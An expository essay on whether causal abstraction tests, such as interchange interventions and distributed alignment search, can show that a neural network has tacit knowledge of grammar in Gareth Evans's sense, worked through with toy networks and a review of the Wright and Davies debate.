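# Causal abstraction as a test of tacit knowledge of grammar in neural networks

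## What did Evans require for tacit knowledge of a grammar?

Tacit knowledge of a grammar is knowledge of a language's rules that a speaker may be unable to state. Philosophers and linguists attribute it to a speaker based on the internal structure that explains what the speaker can do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language*, the topic entered philosophy in the 1960s with Noam Chomsky's claim that every speaker of a natural language knows its grammar. In "Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge" (1981), the British philosopher Gareth Evans held that someone tacitly knows a rule only if a single underlying state explains all the understanding that the rule accounts for.

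Researchers now ask a related question about artificial neural networks using causal abstraction, a method that compares a network's inner workings with a simple symbolic algorithm. They swap part of the network's internal state between two inputs and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. When the algorithm is a grammar, a network that passes this test seems to be a candidate for tacit knowledge in Evans's sense, but whether it has that knowledge depends on exactly what Evans required.

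Different sets of rules can yield the same sentences with the same meanings, as W. V. Quine stressed around 1970, so everything a speaker says and accepts may fit several sets equally well. Nor does fitting a set of rules show that the speaker knows them, since a cyclist's movements fit complicated equations that the cyclist need not know.

### A language of a hundred sentences

Evans's essay, a reply to the philosopher Crispin Wright, is about theories of meaning. Such a theory has a finite set of axioms and derives from them, for every sentence of a language, a theorem that gives the condition under which the sentence is true. Evans's requirement also covers the rules of a grammar, because he wrote of tacit knowledge of "the syntactic and semantic rules of the language" in a passage that Tim Thornton quotes in *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning* (2020).

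Evans's example is a small language, which Wright (1986) describes in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project*. It has ten names (*a*, *b*, *c* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G*, *H* and so on). Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are a hundred sentences. If *a* stands for John and *F* applies to bald things, then *Fa* means that John is bald.

One theory of this language is a list of a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. The axiom for *Fa* is that *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald. The list theory treats *Fa* and *Ga* as unrelated, although both are about John.

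The compositional theory has twenty-one axioms. Ten assign a bearer to each name, and ten give the condition under which an object satisfies each predicate. Under the last axiom, which covers combination, a sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object the name denotes satisfies the predicate. Deriving the truth condition of *Fa* takes three steps. By the axiom for combination, *Fa* is true if and only if the object that *a* denotes satisfies *F*. By the axiom for *a*, that object is John. By the axiom for *F*, John satisfies *F* if and only if John is bald. So *Fa* is true if and only if John is bald, which is an axiom of the list theory. The compositional theory also yields the list theory's axioms for the other ninety-nine sentences, so judgements about what sentences of the language mean cannot favour one theory over the other.

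### From beliefs to dispositions

Evans rejected the simplest way to tie a theory to a speaker, which is to say that the speaker believes its axioms without being aware of it. Wright associates a view of this sort with Michael Dummett, who took talk of implicit knowledge literally. Evans objected that a belief can serve many projects, and that what someone does with it depends on their other beliefs and desires. A rat that has fallen sick from a poisonous food will avoid it, and we may casually say that the rat believes the food is poisonous. A person with that belief could also keep the food from their family, feed it to an enemy, or take small daily doses to build up resistance, but the rat only avoids it. Saying that the rat has a belief adds nothing to saying that the food once made it sick and that it is now disposed to stay away.

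A speaker who knows what a whole sentence means can use this knowledge to agree, to lie or to keep quiet. The supposed belief in an axiom, such as that *a* denotes John, is more like the rat's aversion. Its only use would be to form beliefs about the meanings of sentences containing *a*. Wright looked for a desire that might give this belief another use and found none. John Campbell had objected that ordinary knowledge can have almost as few uses, as with knowledge of the plot structure of *Bleak House*. Wright replied that even here the knower's behaviour varies with their other beliefs and desires, which is all that Evans's argument requires.

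Evans therefore read each axiom as ascribing a disposition. On his definition, a speaker tacitly knows that the name *a* denotes John if and only if the speaker has a disposition that works as follows for any predicate and any condition. If the speaker tacitly knows that the predicate applies to whatever meets the condition, and hears the predicate joined to *a*, the speaker will judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets the condition. Similarly, a speaker tacitly knows that the predicate *F* applies to bald things if and only if the speaker has a disposition that works as follows for any name and any object. If the speaker tacitly knows that the name denotes the object, and hears the name joined to *F*, the speaker will judge that the sentence is true if and only if the object is bald.

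Wright thought it a flaw that each definition relies on the other. He granted that this matches our ordinary view of words, on which understanding a name is understanding sentences that contain it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. But an account of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do and when it will be manifested, and neither definition can do this without the other.

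### Why one state, and not just a regularity

A more serious difficulty is that these definitions mention only judgements about whole sentences. Someone who had learned all hundred sentences by rote would make all of those judgements. If a disposition were just a regular pattern in behaviour, the rote learner would count as knowing the compositional theory, and there would be no difference between knowing one theory and knowing the other.

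Evans responded by taking "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the behaviour. The list theory then ascribes a hundred such states to the speaker, while the compositional theory, by Evans's count, ascribes twenty, one for each word. Two of these twenty states must figure in the causal explanation of the speaker's reaction to any one sentence, and each state must figure in the explanations for ten sentences. A speaker who had learned the sentences by rote would give all the right answers without meeting this condition.

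The states Evans required are standing states, or lasting features of a speaker, since a speaker can acquire and lose them. They differ from current values, which occur in the speaker only while he or she is understanding a particular sentence. When the speaker hears *Fa*, something in the speaker may briefly stand for John. The state Evans required is the lasting one that causes this whenever *a* occurs.

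How could anyone find out which states a speaker has? Evans thought that a satisfactory neurophysiological account of the speaker's competence would settle it. Short of that, Wright reports two kinds of evidence that Evans would have counted as strong support for the compositional theory:

- Acquisition. Speakers come to understand sentences they have never met after exposure to other sentences that contain the same words. A learner who has heard *a* only with other predicates, and *F* only with other names, understands *Fa* at first hearing. If each sentence had its own separate state, practice with the others would give the learner no help with this one.
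- Loss. When forgetting, disease or injury takes away a speaker's competence with a sentence, competence with all the other sentences that share one or both of its words tends to go too. Loss of the state for *a* should remove ten sentences and leave ninety. Loss of the states for both *a* and *F* should remove nineteen, since *Fa* belongs to both groups. A hundred separate states could fail one at a time in any pattern at all.

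Wright agreed that such data would be highly significant, but he thought Evans was wrong to let neurophysiology overrule the evidence from acquisition and loss, because that evidence would decide which neurophysiological theory we settle for. Wright also noted that Evans left open what makes something *one* state. A brain or a network does not come already divided into twenty parts, and the toy example does not rule out dividing it so generously that we might find a "single state" almost anywhere.

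### Davies's mirror constraint

Martin Davies generalized the proposal in 1987 as the mirror constraint, which requires the causal structure of a speaker's competence to match the derivational structure of the theory. In the compositional theory, the derivations for all ten sentences containing *a* use the axiom for *a*, so the speaker's understanding of those ten sentences must have a common causal source. In the list theory, no two derivations share an axiom, so it fits a speaker whose hundred abilities each have a separate causal source.

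The compositional theory has twenty-one axioms, but Evans required only twenty states. Wright objected that anyone with Evans's dispositions for the names and predicates is already disposed to understand their combinations, so the axiom for combining them describes nothing further in the speaker. Yet without that axiom, the theory cannot derive any truth conditions. Davies's subtitle, "can a 5% difference matter?", refers to this one additional axiom on top of twenty.

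There is a theory with exactly twenty axioms. It keeps the ten axioms for names and builds the rule for combining names with predicates into the predicate axioms. Under its axiom for *F*, a sentence that joins *F* to a name is true if and only if the thing the name denotes is bald. This is almost Evans's definition of the disposition for *F*, and his twenty states seem to fit this theory better than the one he meant to defend.

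This issue is central for a grammar, though it looks minor in a toy language. Many of a grammar's rules describe how parts combine, for example how a noun phrase and a verb phrase make up a sentence. A criterion that yielded states for words but none for ways of combining them would miss much of what a linguist wants to ascribe.

According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning*, Davies answered by considering how a speaker revises the theory, as well as how the speaker learns and loses it. Suppose that joining a name to a predicate came to have the opposite significance, so that *Fa* now meant that John is not bald, *Ga* that John is not happy, and so on throughout the language. A speaker with one state for combination could adjust all hundred sentences by changing that state. A speaker who embodied the twenty-axiom theory would have to change ten states, one for each predicate, and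 could change only some of them. The twenty-first axiom therefore does correspond to something that a speaker may have or lack.

Davies also used revision to handle a counterexample of his own, in which the evidence from loss misleads. He imagined a speaker who stores the list theory as a hundred separate entries in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Two types of nutrient feed the cells, and a cell that loses its supply loses its entry. If the supply lines follow the rows and columns of the grid, one blocked line removes every sentence containing *a*, as if the speaker had lost an axiom for *a*. But the speaker has no such axiom, and the supply lines group the entries correctly without being sensitive to the information in them. The difference shows up in revision, because correcting the entry for *Fa* leaves *Ga* as it was, whereas a speaker with a state for *a* who learned that *a* denotes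 Harry would reinterpret all ten sentences.

Thornton doubts that this closes the gap, since there could be a nutrient story for revision as well. Whenever one entry in the grid changed, a device could rewrite the nine related entries to match. The speaker would then revise as if there were an axiom for *a*, but would still use a separate cell to understand each sentence. I think this is a fair objection to relying on revision alone, but it does not affect the requirement that the shared state take part in understanding each sentence.

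Davies's later wording, from 1990, makes that demand explicit. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know*, quotes his central question, which asks whether, when several transitions from input to output share a pattern, there is "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" and mediates them all. If there is, Davies calls the process causally systematic relative to that pattern. A nutrient supply hardly qualifies, since it keeps the entries alive but does not mediate the hearer's transition from a sentence to its meaning. Neither does the rewriting device, which operates between acts of understanding.

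Budding contrasts a system that has a causal common factor with one that has memorised its input-output pairs, and points out that an experimenter can tell them apart by intervening. Changing the common factor alters the outputs for every input of the relevant type, while changing one memorised link alters only one output. Davies denied that networks with distributed representations could meet his conditions, but Budding argues that language models meet a relaxed version of them.

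### Wright's objection: does the content do any work?

Suppose the evidence from acquisition, loss and revision all indicates that a single state underlies the ten sentences with *a*. Wright asked why this should favour an axiom about what *a* denotes. A theorist could keep the list theory and add the causal hypothesis that some single neurophysiological state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. Twenty such hypotheses would capture the whole causal structure without mentioning denotation or satisfaction, so the semantic content of the compositional theory would add nothing to the explanation.

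Alexander Miller replied in defense of Evans and Davies. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning*, he argued that if a theory is satisfactory only if it yields the meanings of sentences, it is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms mention. This justifies calling it a theory of meaning, but it does not show what an axiom adds to a causal hypothesis.

A better answer is that the two accounts make different predictions. The hypothesis that one state lies behind ten sentences implies that a change to the state may affect all ten, but not what they will then mean. The axiom that *a* denotes John also specifies what the state contributes. If that contribution is replaced with the one that *b* makes, the speaker should take *Fa* to mean that Harry is bald and *Ga* that Harry is happy. Wright's theorist could add these predictions to the list one by one, but the result would be the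 compositional theory in another notation. The objection still has some force, because evidence of this kind supports a claim about the role a state plays, and two theories that assign the same roles in different vocabularies will fit it equally well.

Wright preferred a looser relation between theory and speaker. To explain how pigeons find their way home, one would first devise a program that turns what a pigeon senses into directions, and then ask how the bird embodies it. The bird need not believe the program, and Wright saw no reason to expect a separate physical state for each of its axioms. This comes close to what Christopher Peacocke called level 1.5, which specifies the information a mechanism draws on but not its algorithm. The account then depends entirely on what "embody" means, which Wright conceded urgently needed clarification.

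Thornton rejects the word "knowledge" for states that have no connection with reasons, justification or concepts. Evans had already granted that these states are not beliefs, and his causal requirement holds whatever they are called.

### The criterion in numbered form

On Evans's account, with Davies's additions, a system tacitly knows a grammar, or another theory of its language, only if it meets four conditions. Condition 2 is Evans's own criterion, also called the common-cause condition.

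1. The system's performances agree with what the theory implies about the sentences in question.
2. For each axiom there is one standing state of the system that helps to cause, and so to explain, every performance the axiom accounts for. This includes axioms for combination as well as axioms for words.
3. Different axioms correspond to different states, and the states that explain a performance are those whose axioms figure in its derivation.
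4. The states are sensitive to content: a change to one of them alters the performances that depend on it in the way that the matching change to the axiom would alter the theorems.

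## How do researchers test whether a network implements an algorithm?

Evans's criterion is about causes inside a speaker, but nobody can yet change one state of linguistic knowledge in a brain while leaving the rest alone. Artificial neural networks are more accessible. A network computes its output in layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, the activations of its neurons, which the network calculates from the previous layer using fixed weights. An experimenter can record every activation, overwrite any of them partway through a calculation and let the rest run. It is difficult to say which results would show that the network implements a particular algorithm and does not merely give the same answers.

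### Writing an algorithm as a causal model

The usual approach treats both the network and the algorithm as causal models. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) define a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that determines its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the input variables and computing the rest in order. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant. The variable then keeps that value regardless of its usual causes, and the variables that depend on it are computed from the new value as usual.

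A standard example is the hierarchical equality task, which psychologists use to study abstract thought. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs show the same relation, either "same" or "different". In symbols, the answer is (x1 = x2) = (x3 = x4). For two triangles followed by two squares, the answer is True. It is also True for a triangle and a square followed by a square and a pentagon, because the objects differ in both pairs. For two triangles followed by a triangle and a square, it is False. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) write in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that humans and chimpanzees succeed at this task, while pigeons have not.

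The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables between the four inputs and the output Z:

- Y1 is True if x1 = x2, and otherwise False.
- Y2 is True if x3 = x4, and otherwise False.
- Z is True if Y1 = Y2, and otherwise False.

Other algorithms give the same answers. One stores the identity of the first object and makes all the comparisons in the last step. Another looks up each combination of four objects in a table, much as Evans's rote learner has a separate state for each sentence.

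### Interchange interventions

Suppose the base input is three triangles followed by a square. Then Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so Z is False. If the source input is a square followed by three triangles, Y1 is False and Y2 is True, so Z is again False. When we run the algorithm on the base input but set Y1 to its source value, False, Y2 is still False, so Y1 and Y2 agree and Z becomes True.

This operation is an interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching. The prediction in this example is demanding because neither input gives the answer True by itself, so a network that answers True after the matching swap cannot be repeating its answer to the base or the source.

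A single pair of inputs does not rule out other algorithms, though. In the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, the same base and source replace the first triangle with a square. The base then has two unequal pairs, so this algorithm also predicts True. A source with a triangle, a square and two more triangles distinguishes the algorithms better. Y1 is False on this source, so swapping Y1 still changes the answer to True. But the first object is a triangle in both inputs, so swapping its identity leaves the answer False. Researchers therefore test many pairs and compare several algorithms.

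The new value in an interchange intervention always comes from a real input. *Causal Abstraction* contrasts this with activation steering, in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the activations to change the output. Steering can work through activations that are the same for every input and so play no part in how the network tells inputs apart. An interchange intervention on these activations would have no effect, because it would replace each value with itself.

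### Matching groups of neurons to variables

To run the test, an experimenter needs to know which part of the network to swap. In the simplest case, an alignment assigns each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, with no neuron in more than one group, and gives a rule for reading each variable's value from its group. It may leave some neurons out.

Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Let i be an intervention on groups of neurons and ω(i) the matching intervention on the algorithm's variables. Finally, let τ be the rule that translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that has a match,

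τ(Run(L, i)) = Run(H, ω(i)).

In words, changing the network and then reading off the variables gives the same result as making the matching change in the algorithm.

A small hand-built network, adapted from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe, meets this condition. An input of 1 stands for a triangle and 0 for a square. Four hidden neurons compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, and replace any negative result with 0. The first two neurons are both 0 if x1 and x2 match, and one of them is 1 if x1 and x2 differ. This pair therefore corresponds to Y1, and the other pair to Y2 in the same way.

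Let p be the sum of the two neurons for Y1, and q the sum of the two neurons for Y2. The later layers compute |p − q| − 0.99 × (p + q) and replace a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means True, and anything above 0 means False.

On the base (1, 1, 1, 0), the hidden neurons hold (0, 0, 1, 0), so p is 0, q is 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means False. On the source (0, 1, 1, 1), the hidden neurons hold (0, 1, 0, 0). Copying the first two values from the source into the base gives (0, 1, 1, 0). Now p and q are both 1, the subtraction gives −1.98, and the network replaces this with 0. The answer is therefore True, which matches the algorithm's prediction.

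With so few inputs, researchers can check every swap. For a similar network that handles three shapes, *Causal Abstraction* counts 81 inputs, 6,561 pairs of a base and a source, and 531,441 combinations of a base with two sources, which allow both variables to change at once. The network and the algorithm give the same output in every case.

### When single neurons are the wrong units

Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own separate neurons. Training adjusts all of a network's weights to reduce its errors, and nothing in this process reserves particular neurons for particular variables. Researchers have known since the 1980s that trained networks tend to spread one piece of information over many neurons, and that one neuron can carry part of several pieces. If the experimenter swaps only whole neurons, the test can fail even though the network implements the algorithm.

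Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that computes logical "and". Its inputs x1 and x2 are 1 for true and 0 for false. The algorithm copies each input into an intermediate variable, V1 or V2, and answers True if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons, whose values are the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees:

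h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

The network answers True if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs.

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping V1 makes it true in the algorithm. V2 is already true, so the output should be True. In the network, h1 is 0.60 on the source and h2 is 0.94 on the base. Swapping h1 therefore gives a sum of 1.54, which is less than 1.8, so the network outputs False and fails the test.

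But we had no good reason to treat h1 and h2 as the units. If we rotate the pair (h1, h2) back by 20 degrees, we get two new coordinates equal to x1 and x2. Swapping the first coordinate turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). When we rotate forward again, h1 is 0.60 and h2 is 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs True. With these coordinates, the network passes the test for every swap.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) calls a function that re-describes activations in this way an alignment map. The map must be invertible so that it loses no information and the experimenter can turn the edited description back into activations for the later layers to use.

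A broader definition of abstraction adds an alignment map, which re-describes the network. The algorithm must then be a constructive abstraction of the network under that description. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it is for a system to implement a computation. Their account is relative to a class of permitted maps, and the choice of class matters because Sutter and colleagues prove that unrestricted maps make the test trivial. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps.

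### Distributed alignment search

The person who builds the "and" network knows which rotation to use, but researchers have to find the rotation for a trained network. Trying alignments one at a time soon becomes impractical, because there are about 600 million ways to choose 16 neurons from a layer of 32, even without any rotation. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn the rotation from examples.

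1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights. The later steps leave the network itself unchanged.
2. Use the algorithm to make examples. Each example has a base input, one or more source inputs, a choice of which variables to swap, and the output that the algorithm gives after the swap.
3. Choose a layer of the network and decide how many dimensions to give each variable. These dimensions form a subspace, which is a set of directions in the space of the layer's activations. Experimenters usually try several layers and sizes.
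4. Start with an arbitrary rotation. For each example, run the network on the base and the source, and rotate both sets of activations. Copy the source's values into the base along the chosen dimensions, leave the other dimensions as they were, rotate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
5. Measure the error by cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the algorithm's output. A probability of 0.9 means an error of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 means an error of about 2.3.
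6. Adjust the rotation slightly so as to reduce the error, and repeat steps 4 to 6 many times. This is gradient descent, the same procedure that trains networks, but here it changes only the rotation.
7. Score the final rotation on pairs of inputs that played no part in learning it.

The search selects the rotation that best fits the algorithm's predictions, so a good score is evidence for the algorithm only if the search could have failed. To check whether it could, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which performed the task no better than chance. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input.

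### Interchange-intervention accuracy

The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the re-described network, IIA is 100%. Researchers treat a lower score as a measure of how closely the algorithm approximates the network.

For the hierarchical equality task, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network in which a random vector stood for each object. The network answered correctly every time, even for objects it had not met in training. They then made 640,000 examples to learn the rotation for each of three algorithms. The best scores from DAS were:

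| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equality relations (Y1 and Y2) | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Only the first equality relation (Y1) | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

A search over groups of whole neurons reached only 0.60 in layer 1 for the algorithm with both relations. These figures are the best of three runs and come from the examples used for learning, so they may be slightly too high.

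A score of 0.50 on this task is no better than chance. If the experimenter swaps a part of the network that has no effect on the output, the network repeats its answer to the base. That answer is correct whenever the base and the source agree on the swapped variable, so the part scores 0.50 if they agree half the time.

The algorithm with only Y1 does almost as well as the one with both relations because it describes the same process in less detail. It is the full algorithm without Y2, so its last step compares x3 and x4 directly. A high IIA can therefore support several algorithms at once.

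A perfect IIA also does not establish what a subspace contains. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues used BERT, a language model they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. The algorithm had a variable for whether one word entails the other, and DAS found a subspace for it with an IIA of 1.00.

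They then learned another rotation inside that subspace to look for the identity of one of the words, and this scored 0.98. The subspace that seemed to hold a relation between two words was really storing the two words. They also looked for the identity of the first object in the equality network's subspace for Y1, but this scored only 0.51, so that network seems to encode the relation itself.

IIA also depends on the intervention distribution, the base and source inputs that the experimenter draws from. *Causal Abstraction* points out that if the base and source were always the same input, IIA would be the same as ordinary accuracy. Because IIA is an average, a score of 95% could mean scattered errors or complete failure on one kind of input that makes up 5% of the cases. Some theorists measure the worst case instead, which would expose such a complete failure. IIA compares only final outputs,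 so it does not directly check the values of the intermediate variables.

### Swapping along a single direction

Many grammatical features have two values, such as singular and plural, and researchers often study them with a one-dimensional version of DAS. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) applies this version to 29 linguistic tasks. In one task, the base begins "The author near the senators" and the source begins "The authors near the senators". The language model should give "is" a higher probability than "are" as the next word after the base, and a lower probability after the source.

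Let b be the model's activations at some layer and word of the base, and let s be its activations at the matching place in the source. Let a be a direction of length 1. The intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a)a.

Multiplying the matching entries of b and a and adding the results gives the product b·a, which measures how far b extends along a. The formula replaces the amount of a in b with the amount in s.

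For example, let b = (1, 2), s = (8, 3) and a = (0.6, 0.8). Then b·a = 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and s·a = 4.8 + 2.4 = 7.2. The difference is 5, so the intervention adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to b, which gives (4, 6). The new vector extends 7.2 along a, as s does. Along (−0.8, 0.6), the direction perpendicular to a, it still extends 0.4, as b did.

Arora and colleagues learn the direction *a* from 400 pairs of sentences and test it on 100 others. Training raises the probability of the source's continuation after the swap. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, use the same formula to study filler-gap dependencies, in which a phrase is understood in a different place from where it appears. The sentence can end after "I know who the man liked", because "who" is already the object of "liked", but "I know that the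 man liked" still needs an object, such as "him". Boguraev and colleagues learn a direction that makes the model treat a sentence of one kind as if it were the other.

In these experiments, the algorithm has one variable between input and output, and the predicted continuation after a swap is always the one the source input would produce by itself. This test is easier to pass than the one for hierarchical equality, where a swap can produce an answer that neither input gives. For example, a direction in a late layer that only made "are" more likely and "is" less likely could pass, even though it would represent the upcoming verb rather than the subject.

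### The odds score

Both of these studies of grammar use an odds score instead of IIA. It measures how far an intervention raises the probability of the source's continuation relative to the base's. For the example about the author, the score is

log [ (P(is) / P(are) before the swap) × (P(are) / P(is) after the swap) ].

Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.8 and "are" a probability of 0.1 before the swap, and the swap changes these to 0.2 and 0.6. The two ratios are 8 and 3, so the score is the natural logarithm of 24, or about 3.2. A score of 0 means the swap did not change the odds.

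The odds score reflects shifts in probability that don't affect IIA, but a high score does not mean that the model changed its answer. Suppose the model gives "is" 0.8 and "are" 0.01 before the swap, and 0.6 and 0.3 after it. The ratio of "is" to "are" before the swap is 80, and the ratio of "are" to "is" after it is 0.5. The score is the logarithm of their product, 40, or about 3.7. This is higher than in the previous example, yet "is" remains more probable than "are", so the swap would count as a failure under IIA.

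A high score also does not show that the method found something the model uses for grammar. Arora and colleagues tested nine sizes of Pythia model, and the average score for DAS ranged from 3.9 to 10.7, while a random direction never scored above 0.05. But they also confirmed that DAS can make a model produce arbitrary continuations unrelated to the grammatical feature. After they adjusted for this, the score for the one-billion-parameter model fell from 10.7 to 3.3. A linear probe, a simpler method that finds a direction by learning to classify the activations, had an adjusted score of 4.2.

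Boguraev and colleagues take the highest score across layers at each position in the sentence, then divide it by the average for the constructions from which they learned the direction. A score of 1.00 means the intervention works as well as it did, on average, on those constructions. It does not measure how often the model came to prefer the source's continuation.

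## Does passing the test show a common cause?

A high score on interchange interventions shows that a network's later layers use part of its state in the way an algorithm predicts. The test bears on several of the conditions for tacit knowledge. Ordinary accuracy shows whether a system's performances agree with the theory. If a swap makes a network treat a sentence about John as one about Harry, that is evidence of sensitivity to content. If different variables occupy different subspaces, that is some evidence that different axioms have different states. Evans also required a common cause, one standing state behind every performance that an axiom accounts for. It is less clear whether the test bears on this condition, but Evans's toy language is small enough to work out the answer exactly.

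### Two networks for a hundred sentences

Imagine two networks that give the correct truth condition for each of the hundred sentences. Each network has twenty input units, one for each name and predicate. An input unit is set to 1 if its word occurs in the sentence and 0 otherwise. Each network outputs one of a hundred truth conditions.

Network A looks up every sentence separately. Its hidden layer has a hundred units, one per sentence. The unit for *Fa* adds the inputs for *F* and *a*, subtracts 1 and replaces a negative result with 0. It therefore holds 1 when the sentence is *Fa* and 0 otherwise. The network outputs the truth condition assigned to whichever unit is above 0.5.

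Network B has ten hidden units for objects and ten for conditions. The name *a* turns on the unit for John, and the predicate *F* turns on the unit for baldness. A final layer has one readout unit for each truth condition. Each readout unit adds the values of the matching object and condition units and subtracts 1. For *Fa*, the readout for "John is bald" is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the readout for "John is happy" is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The network outputs the truth condition whose readout is above 0.5.

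A resembles Evans's rote learner, and B resembles a speaker with twenty states. Nobody could tell them apart by their answers.

The algorithm to test has two intermediate variables, the object that the name denotes and the condition that the predicate expresses. Suppose the base is *Fa* and the source is *Gb*, where *b* denotes Harry and *G* applies to happy things. If we replace the base's object with the source's, the algorithm predicts "Harry is bald", which neither sentence means. The two sentences have to differ in both words because, if the source were *Fb*, an experimenter could get the right answer by copying the entire hidden layer, without separating the object from the condition.

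In B, the experimenter copies the ten object units. John's unit goes from 1 to 0, Harry's goes from 0 to 1, and the unit for baldness stays on. The network outputs "Harry is bald". Copying the same ten units gives the right output for every pair of sentences, so B scores 100%.

A has no units for names, but it does have a natural candidate for a name subspace, which averages over predicates. To project a state onto this subspace, we replace each unit's value with the average of the ten units that share its name. On *Fa*, one of the ten units for *a* holds 1, so the projection gives each of them 0.1. On *Gb*, each of the ten units for *b* gets 0.1. The swap subtracts the base's projection from the base and adds the source's projection:

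- The unit for *Fa*, the base, ends at 1 − 0.1 = 0.9.
- The unit for *Fb*, the target, ends at 0 + 0.1 = 0.1.
- The unit for *Gb*, the source, also ends at 0.1.

A therefore still answers "John is bald". For every pair that differs in both words, it gives the same answer as it gave for the base input, so it scores 0% on those pairs.

### Could a better rotation help?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) would try many rotations of A's hidden layer and might find a better subspace than this one, but no rotation gives a subspace that passes for every pair.

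Let Q be the projection onto some subspace, and let Q(x, y) be the amount that sentence y's unit contributes to sentence x's unit under the projection. After the swap, the unit for the target *Fb* holds

Q(*Fb*, *Gb*) − Q(*Fb*, *Fa*).

We can average this value over all pairs by averaging Q over every way of shuffling the ten names and the ten predicates. The averaged Q has only four different entries: s for a sentence with itself, n for two sentences that share only a name, p for two that share only a predicate, and o for two that share neither. The target shares only a name with the source and only a predicate with the base, so the average value is n − p.

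One pattern is +1 on the ten sentences with *a*, −1 on the ten with *b*, and 0 elsewhere. The averaged projection multiplies this pattern by s + 9n − p − 9o, and it multiplies the equivalent pattern for two predicates by s + 9p − n − 9o. A projection keeps part of a vector and drops the rest, so both factors lie between 0 and 1, and averaging preserves these limits. The factors differ by 10(n − p), which therefore cannot exceed 1, so n − p is at most 0.1. Meeting the target requires n − p to be above 0.5.

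An average of 0.1 allows success on some pairs, but the number of successes is limited. In each row of a projection, the squares of the off-diagonal entries add up to at most 1/4, so at most three of those entries can exceed 1/4 in size. The target's value is the difference between two off-diagonal entries in a row, and it can exceed 0.5 only if at least one of the two exceeds 1/4 in size. Each target has nine possible sources and nine possible bases, which makes 81 pairs. Each entry appears in nine of these pairs, so three large entries can account for at most 27. A therefore scores at most one third on pairs that differ in both words, whatever rotation DAS finds.

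### Other maps and other layers

A free map removes this limit. We can number A's hidden units from 00 to 99 so that the first digit gives the name and the second gives the predicate. If the base turns on unit 37 and the source turns on unit 52, replacing the base's first digit with the source's gives 57. The map translates this back into a state in which only unit 57 is on, and A gives the right answer. A scores 100%, although it still looks up every sentence separately.

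The map that does this cannot be linear. Suppose we swap the names in *Fa* and *Gb*, so that the two hidden states should become those for *Fb* and *Ga*. Under a linear map, one state gains exactly what the other loses, so the sum of the two states stays the same. In B, the original and swapped pairs have the same sum, because each pair activates the units for John, Harry, baldness and happiness once each. In A, the first pair activates two units and the second pair activates two others, so the sums differ and no linear map can produce the right states. The free map has to contain its own record of which unit goes with which words, and this record provides the structure that A lacks. Sutter and colleagues prove a much more general result of this kind.

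What a pass shows also depends on the layer where the experimenter swaps the name. At the input layer, both networks pass without a map. Turning off the input for *a* and turning on the input for *b* gives the network the sentence *Fb*, so the test measures ordinary accuracy. Language models also receive words separately, so successfully swapping a word's representation in an early layer may show little more than that the model processes the new sentence correctly.

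Testing a hidden layer and allowing only rotations is not enough to solve both problems, as a third network shows.

### A network that passes without a state for each name

Network C has a layer of a hundred sentence units, like A, followed by the object units, condition units and readouts of B. Its unit for *Fa* activates the units for John and baldness, its unit for *Ga* activates the units for John and happiness, and so on for all hundred sentences. Each object unit and condition unit adds up its inputs.

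C passes at the layer of object and condition units for the same reason as B. It also passes at the layer of sentence units, using the averaging subspace that failed in A. After the swap from *Gb* into *Fa*, the units for *a* send John 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0, and the units for *b* send Harry 10 × 0.1 = 1. Baldness receives 0.9 from *Fa* and 0.1 from *Fb*, for a total of 1. Happiness receives −0.1 from *Ga* and 0.1 from *Gb*, for a total of 0. The network outputs "Harry is bald", and the same calculation works for every pair.

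On every sentence, this layer holds the same numbers as A's hidden layer. The score rises from 0% to 100% because the next layer adds up the units for each name, while A requires one sentence unit to be above 0.5. The score therefore depends partly on how later layers use a state, and does not show how the network stores what it has learned.

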